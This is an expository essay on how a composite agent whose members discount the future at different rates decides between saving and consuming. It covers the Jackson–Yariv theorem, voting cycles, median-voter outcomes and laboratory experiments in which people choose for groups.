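# Patient and impatient subagents: how a composite agent chooses between investing and consuming

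## Discounting, investment and agents made of several members

A composite agent makes choices by combining the preferences of several members. Examples include a couple deciding how much to save, a parliament voting on a budget and, on some accounts, one person who wants both to go out tonight and to pay into a pension. Writers on agency often call the members subagents. Each has its own degree of patience and its own utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how good it is for that member.

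When the members differ in patience, the composite agent may plan to save and then spend when the time comes. Its most patient members may also come to control what it saves and spends. Whether either happens depends on the rule by which the members choose together.

### Who the members are

The plainest examples of composite agents are groups of people who hold an asset in common and have to agree on how fast to use it up. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (Millner and Heal, 2018) lists families, business partners who split profits between payouts and new capital, communities that own a natural resource, and countries living off a sovereign wealth fund.

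Husbands and wives have reasons to disagree about saving. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, point to life expectancy, which in their figures was 82 years for American women and 78 for men, and 74 and 62 in Russia. Husbands also tend to be older than their wives. Using Canadian data on couples, the economist Martin Browning estimated that the wife of a 65-year-old man has a remaining life expectancy about 50 percent longer than his. A pound saved for use in fifteen years is therefore worth more to her than to him.

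The idea that one person contains several parties is much older than economics. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) traces it from Plato's charioteer with his two horses to Adam Smith, who set the passions against an inner spectator for whom next week's pleasure matters as much as today's. In the 1980s, Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin modelled a person as a far-sighted "planner" and a myopic "doer". Drew Fudenberg and David Levine later modelled a patient long-run self that gives up some utility to restrain a succession of short-run selves.

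It is unclear how literally to take the division into patient and impatient subagents. Some brain-imaging research suggests separate systems for immediate and delayed rewards, but *Interindividual Variability in Functional Connectivity as Long-Term Correlate of Temporal Discounting* (2015) reports connectivity data that could not settle whether there are two systems or one. The models probably don't require two separate brain systems. Fudenberg and Levine allow that their two selves may be one self with two interacting subsystems.

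Designers of artificial agents meet the same structure when they build a machine to serve several goals or people. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, imagines a household robot that works for Alice and her husband Bob, and sees no reason to assume that they are equally patient. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat a neural network itself as a composition of subagents. In their theory, an agent is a probability distribution that puts high probability on the outcomes it favours. They combine agents by raising each distribution to the power of that agent's weight, multiplying the results and rescaling the product.

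Lee and colleagues then ask when the members gain by joining. If only two outcomes are possible, no choice of weights can make one of two disagreeing members better off without making the other worse off, but with three or more outcomes, every member can gain. Their theory covers a single moment and has no discounting, but a committee that must either invest or consume also faces just two outcomes, and a similar limit applies.

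### Discount factors

The standard way to describe patience is the discounted-utility model. A member with discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, values a stream of consumption c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on at

U = u(c₀) + δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + …

where u(c) is the utility of consuming c in one period. Each further period of delay multiplies utility by δ once more, so a higher δ means more patience. Some economists prefer to write δ as 1/(1 + ρ) and call ρ the discount rate. A δ of 0.8 is a discount rate of 25 percent per period, and a δ of 0.5 is a rate of 100 percent.

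Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) recount the history of the formula in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*. Nineteenth-century economists thought of saving as the outcome of a struggle among motives. In 1834 John Rae wrote that the wish to leave something to one's heirs and the habit of self-restraint encourage saving, while the uncertainty of life and the excitement of a pleasure close at hand discourage it. Paul Samuelson replaced these motives with one number in 1937, though he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a discounted sum. Tjalling Koopmans derived the formula from axioms in 1960, but he did not argue that it was realistic either. Economists adopted it anyway, largely because it was simple and looked like compound interest. A composite agent whose members have different discount factors brings back part of the struggle Rae described,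 as a conflict between members who each have a single discount factor.

### The return at which a member invests

Suppose a member can give up one unit of consumption now and receive R units in the next period. R is the gross return, so R = 1.1 means a gain of ten percent. Suppose also that utility is linear, meaning that one more unit of consumption always adds the same amount of utility, however much the member already has. Investing the unit costs 1 today. It brings R next period, which is worth δR today. The change in the member's discounted utility is therefore

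−1 + δR

and the member gains only if δR is above 1, or in other words if R is above 1/δ.

Jackson and Yariv use an imaginary couple with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. The impatient partner prefers investing to consuming when the return R is above 1/0.5 = 2, and the patient partner does when R is above 1/0.8 = 1.25. At R = 1.1, a unit invested is worth 0.55 to the impatient partner and 0.88 to the patient one, so both would rather consume it. At R = 2.2, it is worth 1.1 and 1.76, so both would invest it. When R is between 1.25 and 2, they disagree. At R = 1.5, for example, the unit is worth 0.75 to the impatient partner, who would consume it, and 1.2 to the patient one, who would invest it.

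Compounding widens the disagreement for long projects. If the unit stays locked away for five periods and then pays out a lump sum, the patient partner wants a little over 3 units back and the impatient partner wants 32. Their thresholds per period have not changed, but they now disagree about any payout between those two amounts.

The rule depends on linear utility. If extra consumption matters less to a member who already has plenty, the test becomes δR × u′(c₁) > u′(c₀), where u′ is the utility of a little more consumption in that period. The choice then depends on how much she consumes in each period as well as on her patience. For example, a member with δ = 0.8 and logarithmic utility who consumes 1 unit today and expects to consume 4 tomorrow will not give up even a small amount now unless R is above 5, because extra consumption will matter less to her tomorrow.

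The rule also applies to consumption, not money, a distinction that Ericson and Laibson credit to Frank Ramsey. Someone who can freely borrow and lend at a rate r values £1 now and £(1 + r) in a year equally, however impatient she is, because she can swap one for the other. Two people with access to the same bank would accept the same investments, those that return more than the bank's rate, and would differ only in how soon they spent the proceeds. The conflict between 1.25 and 2 therefore arises when investing requires consuming less now, as it usually does for people who share a stock and cannot borrow against it.

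This is also why experiments with money are an uncertain guide to discount factors. In a representative German sample that Ericson and Laibson cite, the median person wanted a return of about 30 percent a year to wait for a payment. A Danish study found an average of 28 percent, with large differences between people. If those figures did measure the discounting of utility, a δ of 0.8 per year would be fairly ordinary.

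### Free resources and costly ones

Suppose someone offers the composite agent ten units for free. One member would spend its share on travel and another on books. Patience hardly affects whether they accept, because ten units arriving k periods from now are worth 10δᵏ today, which is above zero for every δ above zero. All the members accept as long as each gets some use out of the units, even if their goals have nothing in common.

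That agreement can fail once members must give up present consumption to get the units, because the sign of −1 + δR depends on each member's δ. The same is true of effort. If an evening's work lowers utility by e now and brings b in the next period, a member approves only if δb is greater than e. Members can disagree in this way even if they have identical tastes and agree about what resources are good for. At R = 1.5, both partners would like to have the 1.5 units next period, but only one thinks they are worth giving up a unit today.

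What the composite does about this depends on its decision rule. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, models an agent as a committee in which each subagent approves a change only if it does not lower that subagent's own utility. Such a committee accepts free resources, but it refuses an investment at R = 1.5 because the impatient member votes no. If the unit is already invested and the proposal is to withdraw and consume it, the patient member votes no and the unit stays invested. The same committee therefore saves or spends depending on where it started. Wentworth's own example is a committee that keeps whichever of two pizza toppings it already has, and he did not consider this wasteful.

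He later changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) argues that members with vetoes can do better by signing a contract before any offers arrive. Each gives up its veto over certain trades, with probabilities chosen so that no member loses on average, and the group ends up behaving like a single utility maximiser. The argument is openly informal and assumes that the members agree about which offers are likely to come. It also leaves open how patient the resulting maximiser would be, which is the main question for a group that saves and spends.

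### Time consistency, time invariance and stationarity

Even a composite agent that has settled on a plan may not carry it out. Economists have three properties in this area that are easy to run together, and Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separated them with an experiment on first-year students in Vancouver. Each student in effect named three amounts:

- a, asked today: the smallest payment next week that she would take instead of $100 now.
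- b, asked today: the smallest payment in week five that she would take instead of $100 in week four.
- c, asked in week four: the smallest payment a week later that she would take instead of $100 at once.

Stationarity means that, at a given date, delaying two options by the same amount of time does not change their ranking. For example, a student has stationary preferences if today she wants $104 for waiting a week, whether the wait begins now or in week four.

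Time invariance means ranking future streams the same way at every date. A student who wants $104 to wait a week, whether asked today or in week four, is time invariant (a = c).

Time consistency means that a plan that is best today is still best when its later steps fall due. Suppose a student says today that $104 is the least she would accept in week five instead of $100 in week four. If she gives the same figure when week four comes, she is time consistent (b = c).

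Any two of these properties imply the third. Halevy proves this for dated payments, and Millner and Heal note that it also holds for whole streams of consumption. A person can therefore have all three properties, only one, or none.

| a | b | c | Property that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $104 | $104 | $104 | all three |
| $106 | $102 | $106 | time invariance only |
| $106 | $102 | $102 | time consistency only |
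| $102 | $102 | $106 | stationarity only |

The person in the second row is a backslider with present bias, which means she is less willing to wait when the smaller reward is immediate than when both rewards are some way off. Each time the date arrives, she is as impatient as before, like the person in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) who always means to save for retirement after one more indulgence. The student in the third row gives the same answers to today's questions but breaks no plan. Perhaps her rent is due this week and she knows she will have been paid by week four. Because of cases like hers, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity. The person in the last row unexpectedly runs short of cash in week four.

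More than half of the students in Halevy's experiment were time consistent, but only three-quarters of the consistent students made stationary choices, and about half of the inconsistent ones had stationary preferences. Present-biased choices on a single day are therefore weak evidence that someone will abandon a plan.

A member with a constant discount factor has all three properties, because each period of delay multiplies value by the same factor δ, whichever period it is and whenever the member evaluates it. A composite of such members need not have them. Jackson and Yariv prove that if the members' discount factors differ, any collective utility function that respects their unanimous preferences and does not copy one member's must be time inconsistent. Millner and Heal point out that this definition of consistency combines stationarity with time invariance. A composite can still keep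 to its plans if its weights on its members shift over time.

### What it would mean for the patient to prevail

Patient members can dominate a composite agent by having more weight in its objective, by owning more of its resources, or by getting the saving rate they prefer. Any of these can happen without the others.

A composite that follows the weighted utilitarian rule maximises a weighted sum of its members' discounted utilities. If the couple consume everything jointly and have linear utility, their threshold is 1 divided by the weighted average of their discount factors. With equal weights, this is 1/0.65, or about 1.54. Raising the patient partner's weight to 0.9 lowers the threshold to about 1.30, and it reaches 1.25 only when the impatient partner has zero weight.

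The partners' shares of ownership can change while their weights stay the same. Suppose each partner owns 100 units and R = 1.5. If the impatient partner consumes her units at once and the patient partner invests his, he owns all 150 units in the next period. He never overrules her, and she prefers to consume her 100 units now because waiting would give her 150 units, which she values today at only 75.

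Control of the saving rate can go to a member who has neither the most weight nor the most wealth. Suppose a committee of three, with discount factors of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, takes a majority vote on whether to invest a common fund. The members favour investing when the return R exceeds 2, 1.25 and about 1.11 respectively. At R = 1.2 only the most patient member is in favour, and she loses even if most of the fund came from her. At R = 1.3 the middle member joins her and the motion passes. On this question the committee behaves as its middle member would alone. Jackson and Yariv warn against expecting this in general. When members vote over a rich enough set of consumption streams, majorities can prefer one plan to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, in which case the votes don't track any one member's preferences.

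## A household with one impatient and one patient member

Jackson and Yariv call the impatient member of their imaginary couple Constantine (δ = 0.5) and the patient one Patience (δ = 0.8). The two consume everything together, get the same utility from it and follow the weighted utilitarian rule with equal weights.

Suppose they can have a treat today that gives each of them 10 units of utility, or a larger one tomorrow that gives each of them 15. Today's treat is worth 10 + 10 = 20 to the couple. Tomorrow's is worth 7.5 to Constantine and 12 to Patience, for a total of 19.5, so they take today's treat.

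If both treats come a day later, the smaller one is worth 5 to Constantine and 8 to Patience, or 13 in all. The larger one is worth 3.75 to him and 9.6 to her, or 13.35 in all. The couple now prefer to wait for the 15, and they still would if both treats were delayed by any number of additional days.

When the day of the smaller treat arrives, the couple face the choice they started with. If they decide again with equal weights, they take the 10 they had planned to pass up, even though neither partner's preference has changed. Constantine always wanted the smaller treat and Patience the larger one.

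### Why distant choices follow the patient member

The larger treat offers a return of 1.5 whichever day it comes. A unit of utility t days away is worth 0.5ᵗ to Constantine and 0.8ᵗ to Patience. His figure shrinks faster, so Patience contributes a larger share of the treats' total value the further off they are.

| Days until the smaller treat | Patience's share of its total value | Couple's discount factor for one more day | Return they need to wait that day |
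|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.650 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 62% | 0.685 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 72% | 0.716 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 91% | 0.774 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.797 | 1.25 |

The couple's discount factor for one more day is the average of 0.5 and 0.8, weighted by the partners' shares of the total on that day. It starts at 0.65 and rises towards 0.8. A return of 1.5 is less than they need to invest today but more than they need for any later day.

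The same thing happens with any number of members and any weights. If member i has weight wᵢ and discount factor δᵢ, the composite agent multiplies utility t periods away by

D(t) = w₁δ₁ᵗ + w₂δ₂ᵗ + … + wₙδₙᵗ

and the ratio D(t + 1)/D(t) is its discount factor for one more period of waiting. Jackson and Yariv prove that this ratio rises with t whenever two members with different discount factors have positive weight, and that it approaches the highest discount factor among the members who count. With two members the reason takes one line of algebra:

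D(t)D(t + 2) − D(t + 1)² = w₁w₂(δ₁δ₂)ᵗ(δ₁ − δ₂)²

The right-hand side is positive, so the ratio rises, unless one weight is zero or the discount factors are equal. Every weighted utilitarian rule that gives both partners positive weight is therefore present-biased, provided they have the same utility function. Changing these weights only changes the range of returns at which the couple can reverse an earlier decision. With equal weights, the range is 1.25 to 1.54. If Patience has nine-tenths of the weight, it shrinks to 1.25 to 1.30.

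For the same reason, if an economist estimates a single discount factor for a mixed population, the average person will look present-biased even if everyone in the population has a constant discount factor. *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014) reports a laboratory test in which people who chose on behalf of a mixed group also tended to show the bias.

Patience has more influence over more distant choices, but this helps her little if the couple can replan. Suppose a prize gives each partner 10 units of utility today and grows by half each day they wait, to 15, then 22.5, then 33.75 on the third day, when they must take it. Today, the couple value these four options at 20, 19.5, just over 20 and 21.5, so their best plan is to wait all three days. After one day they still prefer to wait, but only slightly. After two days they must choose between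 22.5 now and 33.75 a day later. These are in the same ratio as 10 today and 15 tomorrow, and the couple again prefer the immediate option, so they take the prize early.

A couple who could foresee this would take the prize on the first day. They would know that waiting meant getting 22.5 on the second day rather than 33.75 on the third. Getting 22.5 on the second day is worth 29.25 to them, against 30 for taking the prize at once. Constantine would have made the same choice alone. A couple with foresight but no way to commit therefore does exactly what he wants, even though the partners have equal weights.

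If the couple could bind themselves today, they would wait the full three days. Only Patience would benefit, since she values the final prize at about 17.3 today and Constantine values it at about 4.2. Waiting raises their combined value because she gains more than he loses, but he has no reason of his own to agree to it.

### Hyperbolic discounting from a mixed population

Jackson and Yariv also imagine a large society whose members have the same utility function and discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1. The weight such a society puts on utility t periods away is the average of δᵗ over all its members:

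∫₀¹ δᵗ dδ = 1/(1 + t)

The weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. This is hyperbolic discounting, which researchers often use to describe people who grow more patient as rewards move further away. The society discounts this way even though none of its members does. Its discount factor is 1/2 for a one-period wait that starts now and 10/11 for one that starts nine periods from now.

The exact curve depends on how the society compares its members. A very patient member counts many future periods at nearly full value, so her discounted sum is large, and simply adding the members' sums favours her. The society could instead multiply each member's sum by 1 − δ, so that a constant stream of utility counts equally for everyone. The weights are then proportional to 1/((1 + t)(2 + t)), or 1, 1/3, 1/6 relative to the present, so this society is also present-biased.

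Two types of member are enough to produce quasi-hyperbolic discounting, another formula familiar to economists. Suppose a member with weight 1 − β cares only about the present, and the rest share a discount factor δ. The collective weights are then 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The composite multiplies the value of everything after the present by β, and also discounts it at a constant rate. In Jackson and Yariv's version, the impetuous members get the same satisfaction from any immediate consumption, however small, and the society acts as if postponing all consumption carried a fixed penalty.

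One person who is unsure of her own discount factor has to average in the same way. Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2016) make this connection in *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* and then consider members who are not exponential discounters. They show that if the members' discount functions differ but can be ranked by how fast impatience falls, the average is more present-biased than the least biased member, so averaging does not remove a bias that all the members share.

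Their work also limits the claim that the most patient member comes to dominate the group's valuation of the distant future. Anchugina and colleagues prove that if each member discounts hyperbolically, multiplying utility t periods away by 1/(1 + ht), the collective rate for the very long run is the weighted harmonic mean of the members' rates. A lower h means more patience. With equal weights and rates of 1 and 0.25, the collective rate settles at 0.4, and the patient member's share of the value of distant consumption rises toward four-fifths but never exceeds it. The patient member dominates in the table above because an exponential discounter's valuation falls so fast that any difference in δ outweighs everything else at long delays.

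The averaging argument offers an explanation of present bias in individuals. If a person contains several parties who are each consistent but not equally patient, and she gives each the same weight every day, she will plan to save and then spend instead. In *Collective Time Preferences*, an early version of their work, Jackson and Yariv conclude that a decision maker with several such "personalities" must be time inconsistent. We can't safely infer from a person's present bias that she contains such parties, because the bias may have many other causes. Jackson and Yariv also describe the evidence on whether individuals are time consistent as mixed.

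### The Jackson–Yariv theorem

Economists had long suspected that no other rule would help the couple, such as maximising the utility of whichever partner is worse off or penalising plans that favour one of them. In the 1960s, Stephen Marglin and Martin Feldstein noticed that it was hard for a planner to derive a constant discount rate from a society whose members disagreed. Zuber's *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) proves that social preferences that respect unanimity are stationary only if all individuals have the same constant discount rate.

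In Zuber's setting, each individual can have a separate stream of consumption. Jackson and Yariv's members all share one stream, which makes the result harder to prove because there are fewer plans for the members to agree about, so unanimity rules out less. The shared stream can be things the couple consume together, or a household budget that they divide up each month, as long as each partner can predict how much utility a given budget will bring.

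The theorem, which Jackson and Yariv published in 2015, concerns members who each have a constant discount factor between 0 and 1 and a smooth, increasing utility function. It considers any collective utility function, meaning any way of giving each stream a single score, that meets three conditions:

- It is smooth (twice continuously differentiable), so small changes in consumption change the score gradually.
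- It respects unanimity.
- It is time consistent in their sense, which takes time invariance for granted. Putting the same consumption in front of two streams does not change which one ranks higher, and neither does changing the consumption in periods where the two streams are identical.

A collective utility function that meets all three conditions must use the discount factor of one member. If the members all have different discount factors, it must also rank streams exactly as that member does.

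Jackson and Yariv call such a function dictatorial. Pakhnin (2021), in the survey *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, points out that the word is stronger than the result. In social choice theory, a dictator is usually someone who gets her way whatever the others want. The theorem only implies that, for a given set of members, the collective ranking coincides with that of one of them. A rule that always follows the member with the median discount factor would count as dictatorial, even though who that member is depends on who else is in the group.

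The proof starts from Koopmans's axioms, which imply that a continuous and time-consistent composite must have a single constant discount factor. Jackson and Yariv show that any factor other than a member's own violates unanimity.

For example, if the couple choose a collective discount factor of 0.9, which is outside the range between their own, they would prefer 1.2 units tomorrow to 1 unit today, because the 1.2 units would be worth 1.08 today. But the 1.2 units are worth only 0.6 to Constantine and 0.96 to Patience, so both would rather have the 1 unit today.

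The hard part is ruling out a compromise between the two, which looks safer. Jackson and Yariv illustrate this with two extreme members. One has δ = 0 and cares only about the first period, and the other has δ = 1 and cares only about the total. Their utility is linear, and the composite uses the average discount factor, 0.5. The plans below use convenient numbers.

| Plan | Value to member with δ = 0 | Value to member with δ = 1 | Value at average δ = 0.5 |
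|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 31 | 17 |

The uneven plan takes six units from the middle period and adds to the first and last. Both members, whose δ values are at the two extremes, prefer this plan because the impatient one gets an extra unit immediately and the patient one gets an extra unit overall. The composite, with δ = 0.5, prefers the even plan because it cares about the middle period more than the impatient member does and about the last period less than the patient member does.

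The trick works for any set of discount factors. Let the composite's discount factor be δ, and take a plan with the same consumption in every period. Change it by adding a little less than one unit now, 1 − γ, where γ is small, taking away 2/δ units next period and adding 1/δ² units in the period after. A member with discount factor δᵢ and linear utility gains

(1 − δᵢ/δ)² − γ

The square is positive for every member whose discount factor differs from δ, so every such member gains if γ is small enough. The composite has δᵢ = δ, so its square is zero and it loses γ. It avoids this loss only if it has copied a member's discount factor, because that member then also votes no. With curved utility functions, the same argument works for small enough changes.

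Suppose Constantine and Patience adopt 0.65 as a household discount factor. By the formula, they should both welcome a change that gives them about 97 more units today, 308 fewer tomorrow and 237 more the day after. Constantine values the change at 97 − 154 + 59.25, a gain of 2.25. Patience values it at 97 − 246.4 + 151.7, a gain of about 2.3. With the household factor of 0.65, the same change looks like a loss of about 3, so the household would reject it.

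Adding up the partners' discounted utilities, as they did at the start, avoids this mistake. The sum puts a weight of 0.445 on the day after tomorrow, the average of 0.25 and 0.64, while a household discount factor of 0.65 puts only 0.65² = 0.4225 on it. The extra weight lets the couple approve the exchange they both want, but it also makes them more patient about tomorrow than about today. They therefore cannot remove this present bias and still always choose what they both prefer.

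Jackson and Yariv also prove a tighter link. Suppose a composite scores a stream as a weighted sum of the utility in each period, with fixed weights that can follow any pattern. If the members share a utility function that can take any value, and the composite respects unanimity, then its score must be a weighted sum of the members' discounted utilities, so it is either dictatorial or present-biased. Less conventional rules, such as those that penalize inequality between the partners, need not be present-biased in this exact way, but the main theorem shows that they are still inconsistent if they are smooth and respect unanimity.

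### Where the theorem does not apply

If Constantine and Patience had the same discount factor, they could respect unanimity without ever reversing a plan, even if they differed in everything else, including their tastes. They could do this by averaging their utility functions period by period and discounting at their shared rate.

They would also be safe with only two periods. Both partners want more consumption in each period, so they can disagree only about exchanging some now for some later. A household with a discount factor of 0.65, which lies between theirs, never overrules a choice on which they agree. The 97, 308 and 237 exchange needs a third period. Jackson and Yariv's proof of the full theorem, including the part about copying the member's utility function, requires at least five periods, though they think three might be enough.

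Choices between single rewards at different dates don't force reversals either, however distant the dates. If the couple used a discount factor of 0.65, for example, they would value 15 tomorrow at 9.75 and take 10 today instead. They would plan to take the 10 if both treats were a week away, and they would still take it when the week was up. The opening example therefore shows that adding up discounted utilities leads to reversals, but reversals are unavoidable only when the couple choose among whole streams and insist on unanimity.

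Some economists have tried weakening unanimity. Pakhnin describes a proposal by Feng and Ke, originally about successive generations, that requires the composite to follow a unanimous preference only when every future generation shares it. In the couple's case, the household is bound only if tomorrow's Constantine and Patience agree as well as today's. Tomorrow's Constantine would refuse the exchange above, because he would lose 308 units immediately and value the later 237 at only 118.5. The household is therefore free to reject the exchange.

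Feng and Ke show that under this weaker requirement, the composite can use any constant discount factor above that of its least patient member and still give some weight to every member of every generation. It is unclear whether a household should accept the weaker requirement, because it would sometimes have to refuse something both partners want today because of what they will want tomorrow.

### Voting on whole plans

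A group could also vote on plans instead of scoring them. Constantine and Patience can only agree or tie, so majority voting needs a third member. Jackson and Yariv use members with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1, and add a third plan to the two above.

| Plan | Value at δ = 0 | Value at δ = 0.5 | Value at δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even: 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| Late: 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
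| Early: 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

The group's votes form a cycle. The members at 0 and 1 vote for the late plan over the even plan, the members at 0 and 0.5 vote for the early plan over the late one, and the members at 0.5 and 1 vote for the even plan over the early one.

Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. If the group first votes between the even and late plans, then between the winner and the early plan, the early plan wins. Starting with late against early leads to the even plan, and starting with early against even leads to the late plan. Each member can therefore get her favourite plan by setting the order, however patient she is.

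The cycle does not depend on these particular numbers. Jackson and Yariv prove that majority voting over unrestricted streams always produces cycles when there are at least three members with the same utility function and no majority of them shares a discount factor. Members with different discount factors value long streams so differently that a pair of plans can be constructed to split them along almost any lines. The result also holds for weighted votes and supermajority rules. Voting does avoid the couple's original problem, because each member ranks two plans the same way however far off they are, so the group never reverses its vote between them. But because of the cycles, the group may have no best plan.

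Economists had earlier found a version of this problem in growth models, where a society decides each year how much output to consume and how much to invest. Boylan and McKelvey (1995), in *Voting over economic plans*, show that if voters can commit for at least three periods, every feasible plan can be changed slightly into one that a majority prefers. This is true even of the median voter's favorite plan, which many people would expect to win.

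The middle member's favourite plan can lose a majority vote. Suppose a committee whose three members have discount factors (δ) of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has 2,440 units to consume over three periods. Units can be saved but earn no return, and each member's utility is the logarithm of consumption. The middle member's favourite plan is to consume 1,000, then 800, then 640. Someone proposes 1,001, 798 and 641 instead, which uses the same total. The member with δ = 0.5 votes for the proposal to get the extra unit in the first period, and the member with δ = 0.9 does so to get the extra unit in the last, so it wins by two votes to one.

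Pakhnin explains why no plan in such a case ever beats every alternative. If the group starts from the middle member's preferred plan and moves a little consumption from the middle period to the two ends, a member's gain is proportional to (1 − δᵢ/δ)², where δ is now the middle member's discount factor. This is the same square as in the proof of the theorem, and it is positive for everyone except her. Any other plan can also be beaten, because the middle member and one of her neighbours can agree on a small shift between two adjacent periods.

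The result is more lopsided with more voters. *Political Competition in a Model of Economic Growth; Some Theoretical Results* (1991), a companion paper by Boylan, McKelvey and John Ledyard, models two candidates who compete for office by proposing consumption plans. If one candidate offers any voter's optimal plan, the other can win over all the voters, or all but one, by changing consumption in three consecutive periods. If the candidates can commit for only a limited time and choose the plans that lose by the smallest margin, consumption rises and falls in a political business cycle.

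### Voting one period at a time

Boylan and McKelvey also found that the instability disappears if candidates can commit only to the current period's consumption. The candidates then carry out the median voter's favourite plan. The companion paper proves that this is the only equilibrium that arises as the limit of games with longer and longer horizons.

*On Discounting and Voting in a Simple Growth Model* (Borissov, Pakhnin and Puppe, 2015) reaches the same outcome without candidates. Members vote in each period on what share of the available resources to consume, and they correctly expect the results of later votes. Voting on a share matters because if they voted on the number of units, and took the amounts for later periods as settled, they would all agree to consume whatever was left over, and any plan could be an equilibrium.

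With shares, more consumption now means less in every later period, so patience matters. The three committee members would like to consume these shares of the stock:

| Member's discount factor | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 67% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 41% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 37% | 53% | 100% |

Each vote is now about one number, and each member likes a proposal less the further it is from her preferred share in either direction. The middle member's preferred share therefore wins every vote. The committee consumes 1,000 of its 2,440 units, then 800 of the remaining 1,440, then the last 640. This is the same plan that lost to 1,001, 798 and 641 when the members voted on whole plans.

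The two extreme members would still like to outvote the middle member, but they can no longer enforce their agreement. Suppose they vote to consume 1,001 units in the first period, leaving 1,439, and agree to consume 798 in the second. By the second period, the member with δ = 0.5 has already had his extra unit and would now like to consume about 959, while the middle member would like about 799. Both want more than 798, so they outvote the most patient member and break the agreement.

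The inability to make binding commitments thus leads Constantine and Patience to break their plans, but it lets the committee settle on one, because its members cannot commit to the deals that would overturn it.

Borissov and colleagues prove the result for general growth models, including ones with no final period, as long as the members share a utility function. The outcome is time consistent and respects unanimity, which is compatible with the Jackson–Yariv theorem because the outcome is also one member's favourite plan. The result requires members to foresee every later vote, which Borissov and colleagues acknowledge is a demanding assumption. If members also differ in their utility functions and extra investment brings diminishing returns, the median discount factor still determines the only steady state that voting can sustain, but it is unclear whether the group would ever reach it.

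An older way to get the median result is to restrict the ballot. Nathaniel Beck proposed in 1978 that each member nominate a plan and the group vote only on the nominations. The median member's plan then wins. Against a more patient member's plan, hers gets the votes of everyone less patient than her, and the reverse holds against a less patient member's plan. The group never votes on the plan of 1,001, 798 and 641, because it is nobody's favourite.

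Rules like these give the most patient member no special control over saving. Borissov, Bréchet and Lambrecht (2012), in *Environmental Maintenance in a Dynamic Model with Heterogenous Agents*, study patient and impatient households that vote on a tax to repair environmental damage, and the median voter's choice prevails in the long run. With only two kinds of household, the median voter belongs to the larger group. If most households are impatient, the patient ones must accept the level of repair that the impatient ones choose.

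Whose patience determines long-run growth depends on who owns the economy's resources. *Economic Growth and Property Rights on Natural Resources* (Borissov and Pakhnin, 2016) compares two economies that rely on a resource that will run out, such as oil. When the public owns the resource and votes on how fast to extract it, the median discount factor determines the long-run growth rate. When individuals own it privately, the discount factor of the most patient people determines it.

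## Experiments in which people choose for a group

Someone who chooses on behalf of Constantine and Patience might add up their utilities, look after whichever of them does worse, or pick a discount factor she finds reasonable and apply it to both. Jackson and Yariv had 60 people at a UCLA laboratory each make 38 choices for groups of three. Three-quarters of the participants showed a present bias.

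### Tokens instead of waiting

The experiment involved no real waiting because delaying a payment does not necessarily delay anyone's consumption. Students also may not know how much they will need the cash in two months. And they may be present-biased themselves, which would make it impossible to tell whether a group's inconsistency came from combining its members or was already there in each of them.

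Jackson and Yariv therefore used colours in place of dates. A blue token stood for consumption today, a red one for consumption in the next period and a grey one for the period after that. A group member with discount factor δ received one cent for each blue token, δ cents for each red one and δ² cents for each grey one. With δ = 0.9, for example, a member would earn more from 160 red tokens (144 cents) than from 105 blue ones (105 cents). These exchange rates made every member a consistent exponential discounter.

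In the main sessions, subjects saw only the cash values, so they didn't have to multiply tokens by discount factors. Jackson and Yariv ran extra sessions in which subjects saw the tokens and discount factors instead, and their choices were statistically indistinguishable from those in the main sessions.

No subject's choice affected her own pay. After each round, the computer paired the subjects at random, gave each a role in her partner's group, and paid her whatever the partner had chosen for that role. Subjects earned $39 on average, plus $5 for turning up.

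One pair of choices involved a member with δ = 0.2, a member with δ = 0.9 and a third member who received 80 cents whatever happened. The subject first chose between 105 blue tokens and 160 red ones, and in a separate round between 105 red and 160 grey.

| Option | Member with δ = 0.2 | Member with δ = 0.9 | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 now (blue) | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 next period (red) | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
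| 105 next period (red) | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 in two periods (grey) | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

A subject who wants the largest total takes the 105 when it is immediate but waits for the 160 when both options are delayed by another period. The return on waiting is about 1.52 in both cases. By the averaging formula, two equally weighted members with these discount factors need a return of 1.82 to wait today but only 1.29 to wait in the next period.

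More than a third of the subjects reversed themselves in exactly this way. The subjects also faced similar pairs in which the members had different starting amounts. Across all the pairs, Jackson and Yariv classed 75% of the subjects as present-biased and only one of the 60 as time consistent. The rest either had the opposite bias, choosing to wait only when the wait began at once, or switched in both directions.

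The fact that only one subject was consistent is weaker evidence than the direction in which the others switched. To count as consistent, a subject had to choose the same way in every pair, and most people who chose by tossing a coin would also have failed. But if all the subjects had tossed coins, the chance of so many being present-biased would have been about 1 in 10²⁸.

### How much the subjects cared about inequality

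The pair in the table also gives some idea of what the subjects were trying to achieve. Compared with the 160 red tokens, the 105 blue ones give a larger total, more to the worst-off member and payoffs that are closer together. Three-quarters of the subjects chose the blue tokens. The other quarter chose an option that is worse by all three standards, so the answers were fairly noisy. In the delayed choice the standards conflict, since waiting gives the larger total but leaves one member with 6 cents and another with 130. The subjects divided more evenly on that choice.

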